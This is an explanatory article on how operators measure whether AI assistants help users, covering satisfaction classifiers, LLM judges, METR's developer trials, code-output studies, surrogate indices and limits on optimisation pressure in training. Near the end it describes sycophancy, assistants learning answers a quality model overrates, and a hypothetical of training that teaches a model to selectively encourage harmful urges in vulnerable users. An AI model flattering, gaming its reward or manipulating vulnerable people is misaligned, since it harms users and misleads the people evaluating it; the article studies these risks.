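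Like a thumbs-up, a survey at the end of the conversation comes too early to reflect the airline's decision. The operator can write to the traveller six weeks later to ask what the airline decided, but it needs her permission to do so, and more people will have lost interest by then.

Waiting helps with some questions more than others. The traveller knows whether the airline paid, but she can only guess whether it would have paid without the assistant's help or how much time the assistant saved her.

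When users are asked how much an AI tool helped them, their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about their AI tools. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. A researcher who used AI to build an interactive dashboard far faster than by hand could report a large gain in speed even if the dashboard mattered little to the project.

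The answers on value may also be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier evidence that people overestimate what AI does for them. Good survey data are also hard to get. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and it paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, or nearly $50,000 in total.

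### Inferring success from the next message

Users often reveal what they think of an answer without being surveyed. For example, a traveller might reply "Perfect, thanks" or "That's the wrong airline". An operator can have a language model check every conversation for such signs at little cost and without interrupting users.

The 2025 study that sorted ChatGPT messages by topic also used a classifier of this kind, which labelled interactions Good, Bad or Unknown according to whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction. In a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

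To test their classifiers, the researchers had people label 149 messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that two raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce.

| What the raters labelled | κ, model and most common human label | κ, one person and another |
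|---|---|---|
| Whether the message is about work | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Whether the user is asking, delegating a task or expressing something | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Whether the user is satisfied | 0.14 | 0.20 |

If chance agreement were 50%, a κ of 0.83 would mean that the raters agreed 91.5% of the time, and a κ of 0.14 would mean 57%. The model could identify what a conversation was about but was little better than chance at judging whether it had gone well. People did hardly better, and the text often doesn't contain enough information, so a stronger model may not solve the problem.

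The researchers kept the classifier, partly because its labels were somewhat related to users' own ratings. After a thumbs-up, the next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labelled Good as Bad, but after a thumbs-down the two labels were about equally likely. Thumbs-up made up 86% of ratings. If the classifier had labelled every message Good or Bad, 1,000 ratings would have produced about 82 Bad labels after a thumbs-up and 70 after a thumbs-down, so more than half of the Bad labels would have come from users who had just approved of the answer.

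A noisy classifier can still detect a trend, since errors that stay the same from month to month don't create one. But a change in the mix of conversations can create a trend. Self-expression, which includes casual chat, had the highest ratio of Good to Bad, above seven, compared with 2.7 for technical help. Self-expression also grew over the period, so some of the improvement may reflect what people talked about. Technical help may score poorly partly because a user can see at once that code doesn't run.

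Microsoft's SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics) gives the model more guidance. A language model first reads conversations that people have labelled and lists signs of satisfaction and signs of dissatisfaction. A model then checks new conversations against both lists. The version of the prompt printed in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) requires the model to give the numbers of the signs it found, a verdict, its confidence and a one-sentence reason, so a reviewer can see the basis for each verdict. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score to get a number between −100 and 100.

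*Speaking the Right Language* describes SPUR's scoring guide as human-validated, but SPUR did less well in another team's test. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) compares it with a newer method on three collections of dialogues labelled for whether the system had met the user's needs. SPUR scored between 32.1 and 67.1 out of 100, depending on the collection and the measure. The test put SPUR at a disadvantage because SPUR predicts only satisfaction or dissatisfaction, so the researchers had to treat a band of middle scores as neutral.

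Follow-up questions are the hardest messages to interpret. *BoRP* (2026) rates user acceptance on a five-level scale, from 1 for insults or total rejection to 5 for strong praise, and a logically related follow-up question scores 4. But a question such as "Does that apply if I booked through an agent?" is as ambiguous as any other extra message.

Many satisfied users send no further message, so the operator has nothing to classify. These methods also can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one that the user believes. A traveller who reads the wrong deadline and replies "Great, I'll file tonight" counts as satisfied. The people who checked the ChatGPT satisfaction labels saw only what the user wrote, not the assistant's answer.

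### Grading conversations with an LLM judge

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades an assistant's output. It can assess the answer itself, so it doesn't need a reaction from the user. The operator gives it the transcript and a list of questions. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), people and a language model answer the same questions, including whether the reference documents could resolve what the user asked, whether the number of exchanges was reasonable, and how satisfied they would have been in the user's place. The operator can then compare the judge's answers with people's.

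How well a model judge agrees with people depends on the question it is judging. The satisfaction classifier above had a κ of only 0.14, even though it was GPT-5, a strong model of its time. The *DeepTRACE* judge's verdicts on whether a source supports a statement correlated moderately with people's. A judge that has passed a test on one question may therefore be unreliable on another.

An operator that knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Suppose people check a sample and find that the judge passes 90% of successful conversations and 40% of failed ones. If it passes 80% of all conversations, then

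success rate = (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 80%

Suppose a new version of the assistant succeeds equally often but writes more persuasive wrong answers. The judge still passes 90% of successes but now passes 60% of failures, so the overall pass rate rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 84%. An operator using the judge's old error rates would calculate a success rate of 88%, although the true rate is still 80%. People therefore need to recheck the judge whenever the assistant changes much.

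Language models' preferences can also differ from users'. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two using votes on 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked answers only against others to the same question, because popular questions attract more votes regardless of answer quality. They then had four language models rank sets of four answers.

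| Judge | Average rank correlation with votes | Picked the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.13 | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek | −0.08 | 14.1% |
| Llama | 0.00 | 8.2% |
| Claude | 0.18 | 16.4% |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 25.0% |

When told to write answers for higher engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. But real votes were more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning.

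This doesn't show that LLM judges are bad at recognising useful answers, because votes are a form of engagement, which is itself a proxy. Votes come from a site's passing readers, most of whom didn't ask the question, and a judge that predicted them perfectly might just reward emotion, as Facebook's ranking did. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as signals from a platform rather than direct measures of preference. They also had 100 people compare AI answers with real ones, and the participants said they would rather endorse the AI answer in 60.4% of comparisons. The models' preferences were therefore closer to people's choices in the side-by-side test than to users' votes.

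The study gives operators a reason to validate judges on real data. A simple predictor trained on AI-generated answers ranked other AI-generated answers almost perfectly, with scores that had a 0.95 correlation with target engagement, but on real answers the correlation was −0.07. An operator that tested its judge only on simulated conversations could be misled in the same way.

### Checking the outcome: METR's trials of coding assistants

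Operators usually can't observe outcomes such as the airline's decision. Programming is a partial exception because code either runs or fails, other developers review it, and much of the work is public. But to learn what an assistant contributed, researchers also need to know what would have happened without it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task, and they recorded how long each one took. The 246 tasks averaged two hours.

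The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. A developer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would think the same task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

These experts were judging their own work and still got the direction of the effect wrong. They knew whether they had finished each task, but they couldn't observe the same task done without AI. The traveller would have the same difficulty if the operator asked how much the assistant had helped.

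Earlier experiments had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and AI can raise those counts by writing wordier code or splitting a job into smaller parts. To avoid this, Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip. The stricter design cost a considerable amount, roughly $74,000 for 16 developers who worked about 490 hours in total at $150 an hour.

The 19% figure is now out of date, since the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial also covered only experienced developers working on large, mature projects. In August 2025, METR began a new trial with newer tools, including agents that carry out whole tasks. Its 57 developers completed over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For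 the newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the current effect. It believes the true speedup in early 2026 was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

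Holding tasks back from a trial can hide all the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on eight of them but cuts the other two to half an hour each. With AI, all ten take 17 hours instead of 20, a saving of 15%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

The first trial also had this problem to some degree. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not wanted to risk a "no AI" assignment on important or daunting tasks, and had left out large, open-ended ones. The slowdown may therefore have been smaller across all his work.

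Agents also made it harder to record how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers told METR that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI. If so, time alone is an incomplete measure. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and tasks that participants can't choose.

### More code, fewer finished products

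Many companies count output instead of running trials. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the program.

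The company reached its target in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI, at April's level of use, multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods estimated that starting to use AI raised output by an average of about 14% and 18%. Neither result was statistically clear, though these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

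The researchers looked for signs that engineers were gaming the target and found little. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

But a merged pull request no longer implied as much human review. The share that a person had reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, and the number without a written human comment rose from about 61 to 245.

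The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. This measure could still miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that their checks "do not show the value of the added code". *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites another study in which the extra review work offset the gain in throughput.

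In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at stages closer to its users. They compared more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
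|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that counted lines of code would report a seventeenfold gain from tools that raised the number of releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither easily replaces the other.

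In a simple version of such a model, code *C* and human effort *H* produce finished software *Y*:

*Y* = (0.5*C*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If *C* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises *Y* by 21%. A tenfold increase in code raises *Y* by 26%, and unlimited code would add hardly anything more.

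Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had increased since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data fit both explanations.

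Downloads and ratings are proxies too. A shopkeeper who uses an assistant to write an inventory program for her own shop may get what she wanted without releasing anything. The marketplace data also leave out software that companies write for internal use. Each step from code to release to use is closer to a benefit for somebody, but takes longer to observe and depends more on factors other than the assistant. The last steps may reflect benefits to the app's customers rather than to the developer who asked for help.

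### Changing goals, uncertain outcomes and privacy

Whichever method an operator uses, one difficulty is that goals change during a conversation. The traveller may arrive wanting a refund, learn that her insurance would pay more, and leave to make a claim there instead. A judge that compares the result with her first message would record a failure. Comparing it with her final goal seems fairer, since learning about a better option is a benefit, but the judge would then also record a success if the assistant had talked her into accepting a voucher. To separate the two cases, someone has to check whether what the assistant told her was true.

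Goals can also change before the conversation starts. Some developers told METR that they took on different kinds of work once they had agents. A trial with a fixed list of tasks measures how much faster people do those tasks, but it leaves out work they would never have attempted by hand, including both valuable projects and dashboards that nobody needed.

Users can't always judge whether they reached a goal, and knowing the outcome doesn't always settle the question. If an assistant correctly tells many travellers that claims like theirs succeed 70% of the time, about three in ten will still lose, even though the advice was sound. Outcomes across many users can show whether the 70% figure is about right, but one traveller's result is weak evidence about the advice she got. Someone who wants help deciding whether to leave a job may never have an outcome to check, because nobody will know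 how the other choice would have turned out.

Following outcomes also requires personal information. To learn what happened to the traveller's claim without asking her, the operator would need access to her email or her airline account. Even reading conversations is intrusive. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the researchers used automated tools to classify users' messages and did not read them. This is probably why people tested the satisfaction classifier on a public collection of conversations, whose users may differ from ChatGPT's.

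The same study withheld some results for groups of fewer than 100 users. This protects individuals, but it can also hide harm to a small group. An operator could ask users to volunteer their outcomes, but it would then face a selection problem like METR's, because users with questions about debt or illness are probably less willing to report what happened than users with questions about flights.

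## How better measures enter launch decisions and training

Outcomes such as the airline's decision are usually known too late for launch decisions. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They say that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Operators can still use a slow or costly measure in launch decisions by predicting it from faster measures, or by collecting it from a sample of users to check changes that look good on other measures.

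### Predicting a slow outcome from fast ones

A *surrogate* is an early measure used to predict the effect of a change on a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if, among people with the same surrogate value, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received.

Suppose an operator asks users the next day whether an answer worked, but ultimately wants to know whether the problem is still solved six weeks later. Prentice's condition holds if users who gave the same next-day response do equally well at six weeks, whichever version of the assistant they used. Under this condition, a new version can change the six-week outcome only by changing users' next-day responses.

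One surrogate rarely captures the whole effect of a change, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method uses two sets of data. The experiment records each person's version, surrogates *S* and background *X*, but ends too early to record the outcome *Y*. Older records contain *S*, *X* and *Y* but nothing about the new version. The analyst then takes three steps:

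1. Use the older records to predict the outcome from the surrogates and background. This prediction is the *surrogate index*, μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index in the control group from the average in the group with the new version.

With a linear model, the predicted effect on the outcome is found by multiplying the effect on each surrogate by its regression coefficient and adding the results. Suppose a change raises next-day reports of success by 4 percentage points and lowers repeat questions by 2, and the coefficients estimated from older records are 0.5 and −0.3. The predicted effect is 4 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.3) = 2.6 points.

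The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the groups in the experiment are alike apart from the version, as random assignment ensures on average.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's condition holds for the surrogates taken together.
- *Comparability*: people with the same surrogates and background have the same outcomes, on average, in the older records and in the experiment.

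Neither data set contains both the version and the outcome, and Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications in such data. An operator can check them only by running some experiments long enough to observe the outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested an index that predicts long-term outcomes from short-term measures, using data from a Californian job-training programme that researchers had followed for nine years. They set aside the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and the records of who had received training at three others. An index built from the first six quarters of data came close to the long-term effect on employment measured directly, with standard errors 35% smaller. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the outcome that the short-term measures don't predict. The test was favourable because all four sites ran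 the same kind of programme, whereas a new version of an assistant may behave unlike any earlier one.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A customer-targeting policy that optimised only revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

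### The surrogate paradox

A change can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome, even if the surrogate has predicted the outcome well in the past. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose that in the older records, 80% of users who said the next day that an answer had worked had a solved problem six weeks later, compared with 30% of other users. The operator now tests a version of the assistant that sounds more confident.

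| | Current version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say the next day that the answer worked | 60% | 70% |
| Predicted share with a solved problem at six weeks | 60% | 65% |
| Actual share among those who said it worked | 80% | 70% |
| Actual share among the rest | 30% | 30% |
| Actual share among all users | 60% | 58% |

The index predicts a gain of 5 points, but the true effect is a loss of 2. The confident tone persuaded some users that a wrong answer was right, so they stopped looking for a better one. Prentice's condition fails because users who gave the same reply did worse with the new version. A larger experiment would make the operator more confident in the prediction without correcting it.

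Athey and colleagues describe the same danger in advertising. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them often bought the product, so clicks predicted purchases. But clickbait raises clicks without raising interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate would probably reduce the error in predicting purchases. An operator of an AI assistant could similarly combine users' reports with checks of whether the answers were correct.

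Surrogates can also mislead when something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, people with more free time use a service more this week and are more likely to be using it next year. A product change that increases use this week doesn't give people more free time, so it may not increase use next year. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such common causes leads analysts to overestimate long-term effects, and engagement may rise while retention falls. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where several methods based on observational data gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign.

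Most of the workshop's participants nevertheless thought reversals were rare. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that being able to run more tests outweighs the extra reliability of longer ones. This evidence is more reassuring about ordinary changes than about attempts to serve users better, because the reversals participants knew of were concentrated in a few areas, including changes to content quality.

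The long-term outcomes in this research are also mostly business outcomes, such as retention and revenue. To predict whether users reach their goals, the operator needs past records of whether they did.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, assume that a new A/B test resembles a company's earlier ones, instead of making causal assumptions about each surrogate. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

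quality = *r*/√(1 + noise/signal)

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the error in the proxy's measured effect, and signal is the variance of its true effects across tests. Noise shrinks as a test includes more users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. The table uses invented values for two proxies.

| Proxy | *r* | Noise/signal with 1 million users | Quality with 1 million users | Quality with 100 million users |
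|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-day reports of success | 0.8 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Return visits | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

In the smaller test, return visits are the better guide, even though reports of success are much more closely related to the outcome. An operator may therefore have a sound statistical reason to prefer return visits until it can run larger tests or get more people to reply.

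Tripuraneni and colleagues used the method on 307 A/B tests of a recommender system to find the best weighted average of three proxies for each size of test. On held-out tests, the weighted average had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of combining the proxies and 0.258 for the best single proxy. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, a quality of 0.302 means that the measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time. Many of the mismatches would involve effects too small to matter.

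The study also shows that a sensitive metric can be a poor one. One proxy detected a clear effect in 37% of tests, about twice as often as the weighted average. But on a score that rewards agreement with the long-term metric and penalises contradiction, that proxy got 0.222 and the weighted average got 0.666.

An operator that compares measured effects across past tests will overestimate how well its proxies predict the outcome. If one group in a test happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both the proxy and the outcome will be higher in that group. Over many tests, the two will look related even if none of the tested changes had any effect. The remedy Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each test's users at random and compare the proxy's effect in one half with the outcome's effect in the other.

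The relationship between an early measure and a later outcome can also break when a team starts to exploit it. One workshop participant described a team that found that engagement at seven days predicts engagement at sixty, and then sent notifications every seven days. The notifications raise the early measure, but not for the reasons that once made it predictive. Participants generally preferred simple surrogates, such as the short-term effect on the long-term metric itself, partly because people can tell why they changed. Meta's offline evaluator, which Li and colleagues audited, is a further step removed from long-term outcomes because it predicts the results of A/B tests that are themselves short.

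### Google's long-term experiments on advertising

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines a case at Google where a short test gives too favourable a result. Users can become less inclined to interact with the adverts on Google's results page (*ads blindness*) or more inclined to (*ads sightedness*). To measure this learning, the researchers showed two groups different adverts for a long period and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in click rates reflected what users had learned earlier.

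According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effects followed a simple curve that rose steeply at first and then levelled off. If *L* is the eventual effect and *k* sets the speed of learning,

effect after *t* days = *L*(1 − exp(−*t*/*k*))

Suppose showing more adverts immediately raises revenue by 6% but eventually makes users click 8% less, and *k* is 60 days. After two weeks, clicking has fallen by only about 1.7%, so revenue is still up by 4.2%. The gain disappears after about 74 days, and revenue eventually settles 2.5% below its original level. A two-week test would therefore lead the company to launch a change that loses money. In 2013, ads-blindness studies on mobile devices led to a series of launches that halved the number of adverts on Google's mobile search traffic.

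In this case, what helped the company's long-term revenue also helped its users, because people who saw poor adverts could respond by ignoring them. An assistant's users can ignore poor answers in the same way only when the failure is visible to them.

### Composite targets and guardrails

Most changes affect several measures, so a company needs a rule for combining them. Sigerson and colleagues define an *overall evaluation criterion* as a single metric used to decide whether a change succeeded. It is often a *composite target*, a weighted sum of several measures, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. If a change worsens a *guardrail metric*, the company does not launch it, however much the other measures improve.

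Suppose an operator tests a friendlier version of its assistant on 100,000 users and keeps another 100,000 on the current version. With the friendlier version, 42.2% of users return within a week, compared with 41.0% for the current one, a rise of 1.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.6). Two weeks later the operator asks users whether the answer solved their problem, and 4,000 people in each group reply. The share who say yes is 68.5% with the friendlier version and 70.0% with the current one, a fall of 1.5 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.5 to a rise of 0.5). The last column of the table shows the verdicts if a far larger test produced the same percentages with 100,000 replies per group. The interval would then narrow to a fall of between 1.1 and 1.9 points.

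| Launch the new version if ... | 4,000 replies per group | 100,000 replies per group |
|---|---|---|
| return visits clearly rise | Launch | Launch |
| return visits + 0.5 × satisfaction rises | Launch | Launch |
| return visits + satisfaction rises | Reject | Reject |
| return visits clearly rise and satisfaction does not clearly fall | Launch | Reject |
| return visits clearly rise and the data rule out a fall in satisfaction of over 2 points | Reject | Launch |
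| satisfaction clearly rises | Reject | Reject |

Whether the composite target favors a launch depends on how it weights satisfaction against return visits. Return visits rise by 1.2 points and satisfaction falls by 1.5, so the operator should launch if it values a point of satisfaction at less than 0.8 points of return visits. No statistical method can supply that value, because the operator is choosing how much dissatisfaction to accept in exchange for extra visits. The result is also subject to chance, nearly all of it because there were few survey replies. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes a way to weight a proxy against the metric the company ultimately cares about, giving the proxy more weight when true effects on it more closely track true effects on that metric.

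A rule that blocks only clear falls in satisfaction is easier to pass with a small survey, which will detect few of them, so an operator that measures satisfaction badly will launch more changes. The rule with a 2-point margin is harder to pass with a small survey because it requires evidence that any fall is smaller than 2 points. It seems the better rule, but it still permits some harm. Ten launches that each lowered satisfaction by 1.5 points would lower it by 15 points in total without breaking the rule. To catch this, an operator can keep a group of users on an old version for several months and compare their satisfaction with everyone else's.

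A guardrail based on a metric protects only what that metric measures. Facebook refused to launch changes that materially reduced meaningful social interactions, a rule that protected engagement but blocked measures meant to protect users. OpenAI promised to let testers' concerns stop a launch. That guardrail doesn't depend on a metric, so it suits problems that nobody has yet learned to measure. In the example, the operator should also check whether the new version changed who replied to the survey.

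### Surveys, quality ratings and user controls in ranking

Social media platforms have been adding such measures to their ranking formulas for years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. The paper confirms that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. For example, when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users' time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Participants also generally believed that adding many kinds of quality rating increased retention further.

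A quality rating is a score for a post or video that doesn't depend on who is viewing it, such as a reviewer's judgement that a headline is clickbait. Participants often found that quality and predicted engagement were negatively correlated, so promoting quality reduces engagement somewhat at first. The table has two examples from Cunningham and colleagues and one from Sigerson and colleagues.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
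|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality ratings from ranking for a random group | Views of posts rose about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |

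In each case, a short test that measured only use would have favoured the version that people used less in the long run. These cases are probably unusual. Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought published accounts overstate reversals because reversals are more interesting. The later effects were also measured by use, so they show that quality can benefit the platform but not how much users benefited.

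Platforms also ask people about particular posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. They survey a random sample of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms did this, and one reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. That is low, but if errors are normally distributed, the post with the highest prediction out of 100 would still be about half a standard deviation better than average. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

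A company can considerably influence survey results by how it words the questions. Several participants had found that asking whether a post made someone angry produced very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. A company can thus present a decision it has already made as its users' preference. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

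Survey questions about people's lives in general rarely detect the effect of a ranking change. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in general well-being between users with its new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Ranking changes typically move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 6,300 replies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Finding no effect therefore doesn't show that there is none. These experiments also miss any effect that comes from publishers changing what they post, because both groups see those posts.

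User controls, such as "see less like this", record a deliberate choice, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use them. Use depends heavily on the default setting. An internal Meta document reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn that setting on, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. Even rare signals can help. When Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, ratings of whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But some users report posts to hide them from others, so platforms limit the influence of any one person's reports.

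An assistant's operator could adapt all three methods by checking answers for accuracy, asking a sample of users about a conversation, and offering settings such as a more critical tone. A platform can rate a video once and reuse the score for every viewer, but an assistant writes a new answer each time. The operator therefore needs a model that predicts the quality of answers no reviewer has seen, and training can teach the assistant to write answers that this model overrates.

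### Limits on optimisation pressure in training

Developers can reduce this risk by limiting how far training moves the assistant from a *reference model*, usually the model before reinforcement learning, for example with the KL penalty described earlier. In the ideal case, strengthening this penalty has the same effect as weakening the optimisation in Shapira and colleagues' model of sycophancy, so training increases agreement less when voters slightly prefer it.

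A stronger penalty reduces the damage from a bad reward, but it can't make the model more accurate than it was before this training. It also limits improvements that the reward correctly favors. If the reference model already flatters users, the penalty makes that harder to correct.

The divergence is also an average over conversations, so a large change in a few of them raises it only slightly. Suppose training teaches a model to encourage harmful urges in 90% of its replies to vulnerable users instead of 1%, and those users account for 2% of conversations. The average KL divergence is then about 0.08, compared with about 0.64 for choosing the best of four drafts in every conversation. A penalty loose enough to allow that mild improvement would easily allow the selective manipulation that Williams and colleagues found in their simulations.

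*Early stopping* means ending training when an independent measure of quality stops improving. Using that measure to pick a version can make the chosen version look better than it is. Suppose an operator saves ten equally good versions during training, each of which succeeds in 70% of conversations, and tests each on 400 conversations. The version with the best result will appear, on average, about 3.5 percentage points better than it is. Early stopping also halts all training at once, so stopping when flattery begins to do harm also prevents any further gains in accuracy.

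Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan offer a stronger guarantee in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour, and they replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, Σ *P*(*x*)²/*Q*(*x*) − 1, where *P* and *Q* are again the new and original models' probabilities. If the correlation is *r*, and each gain is in standard deviations under the reference model, then

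true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²)/*r*

The second term in the brackets is the largest gain that the proxy's errors alone could have produced. If *r* is 0.5 and χ² is 0.25, that term is about 0.43. A proxy gain of 0.48 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.09, but with a proxy gain of 0.40, the true value could still have fallen slightly.

This penalty handles rare, extreme scores better. In the earlier example, a model gives an answer with a huge score once in a thousand replies. The KL divergence is tiny, but the χ² divergence is about 1,000, so the penalty would be severe.

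To use the guarantee, however, the operator must know how well its reward correlates with whether users reach their goals. It could estimate this from a sample of conversations with known outcomes. If it used thumbs-up ratings instead, the formula would guarantee only an improvement in ratings. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so some users may still be worse off, and it is very weak when the correlation is low.

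### The dispute over well-being as a target

Developers still have to decide what the reward should measure. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that language model providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised and evaluated for long-term well-being. They intend it for conversations about relationships, moral choices and self-improvement, and accept that immediate preferences are a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising.

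Anderson and colleagues mainly argue that some harm builds up over many conversations and can't be detected by rating single replies. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant answers that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson and colleagues also cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI but were no better off.

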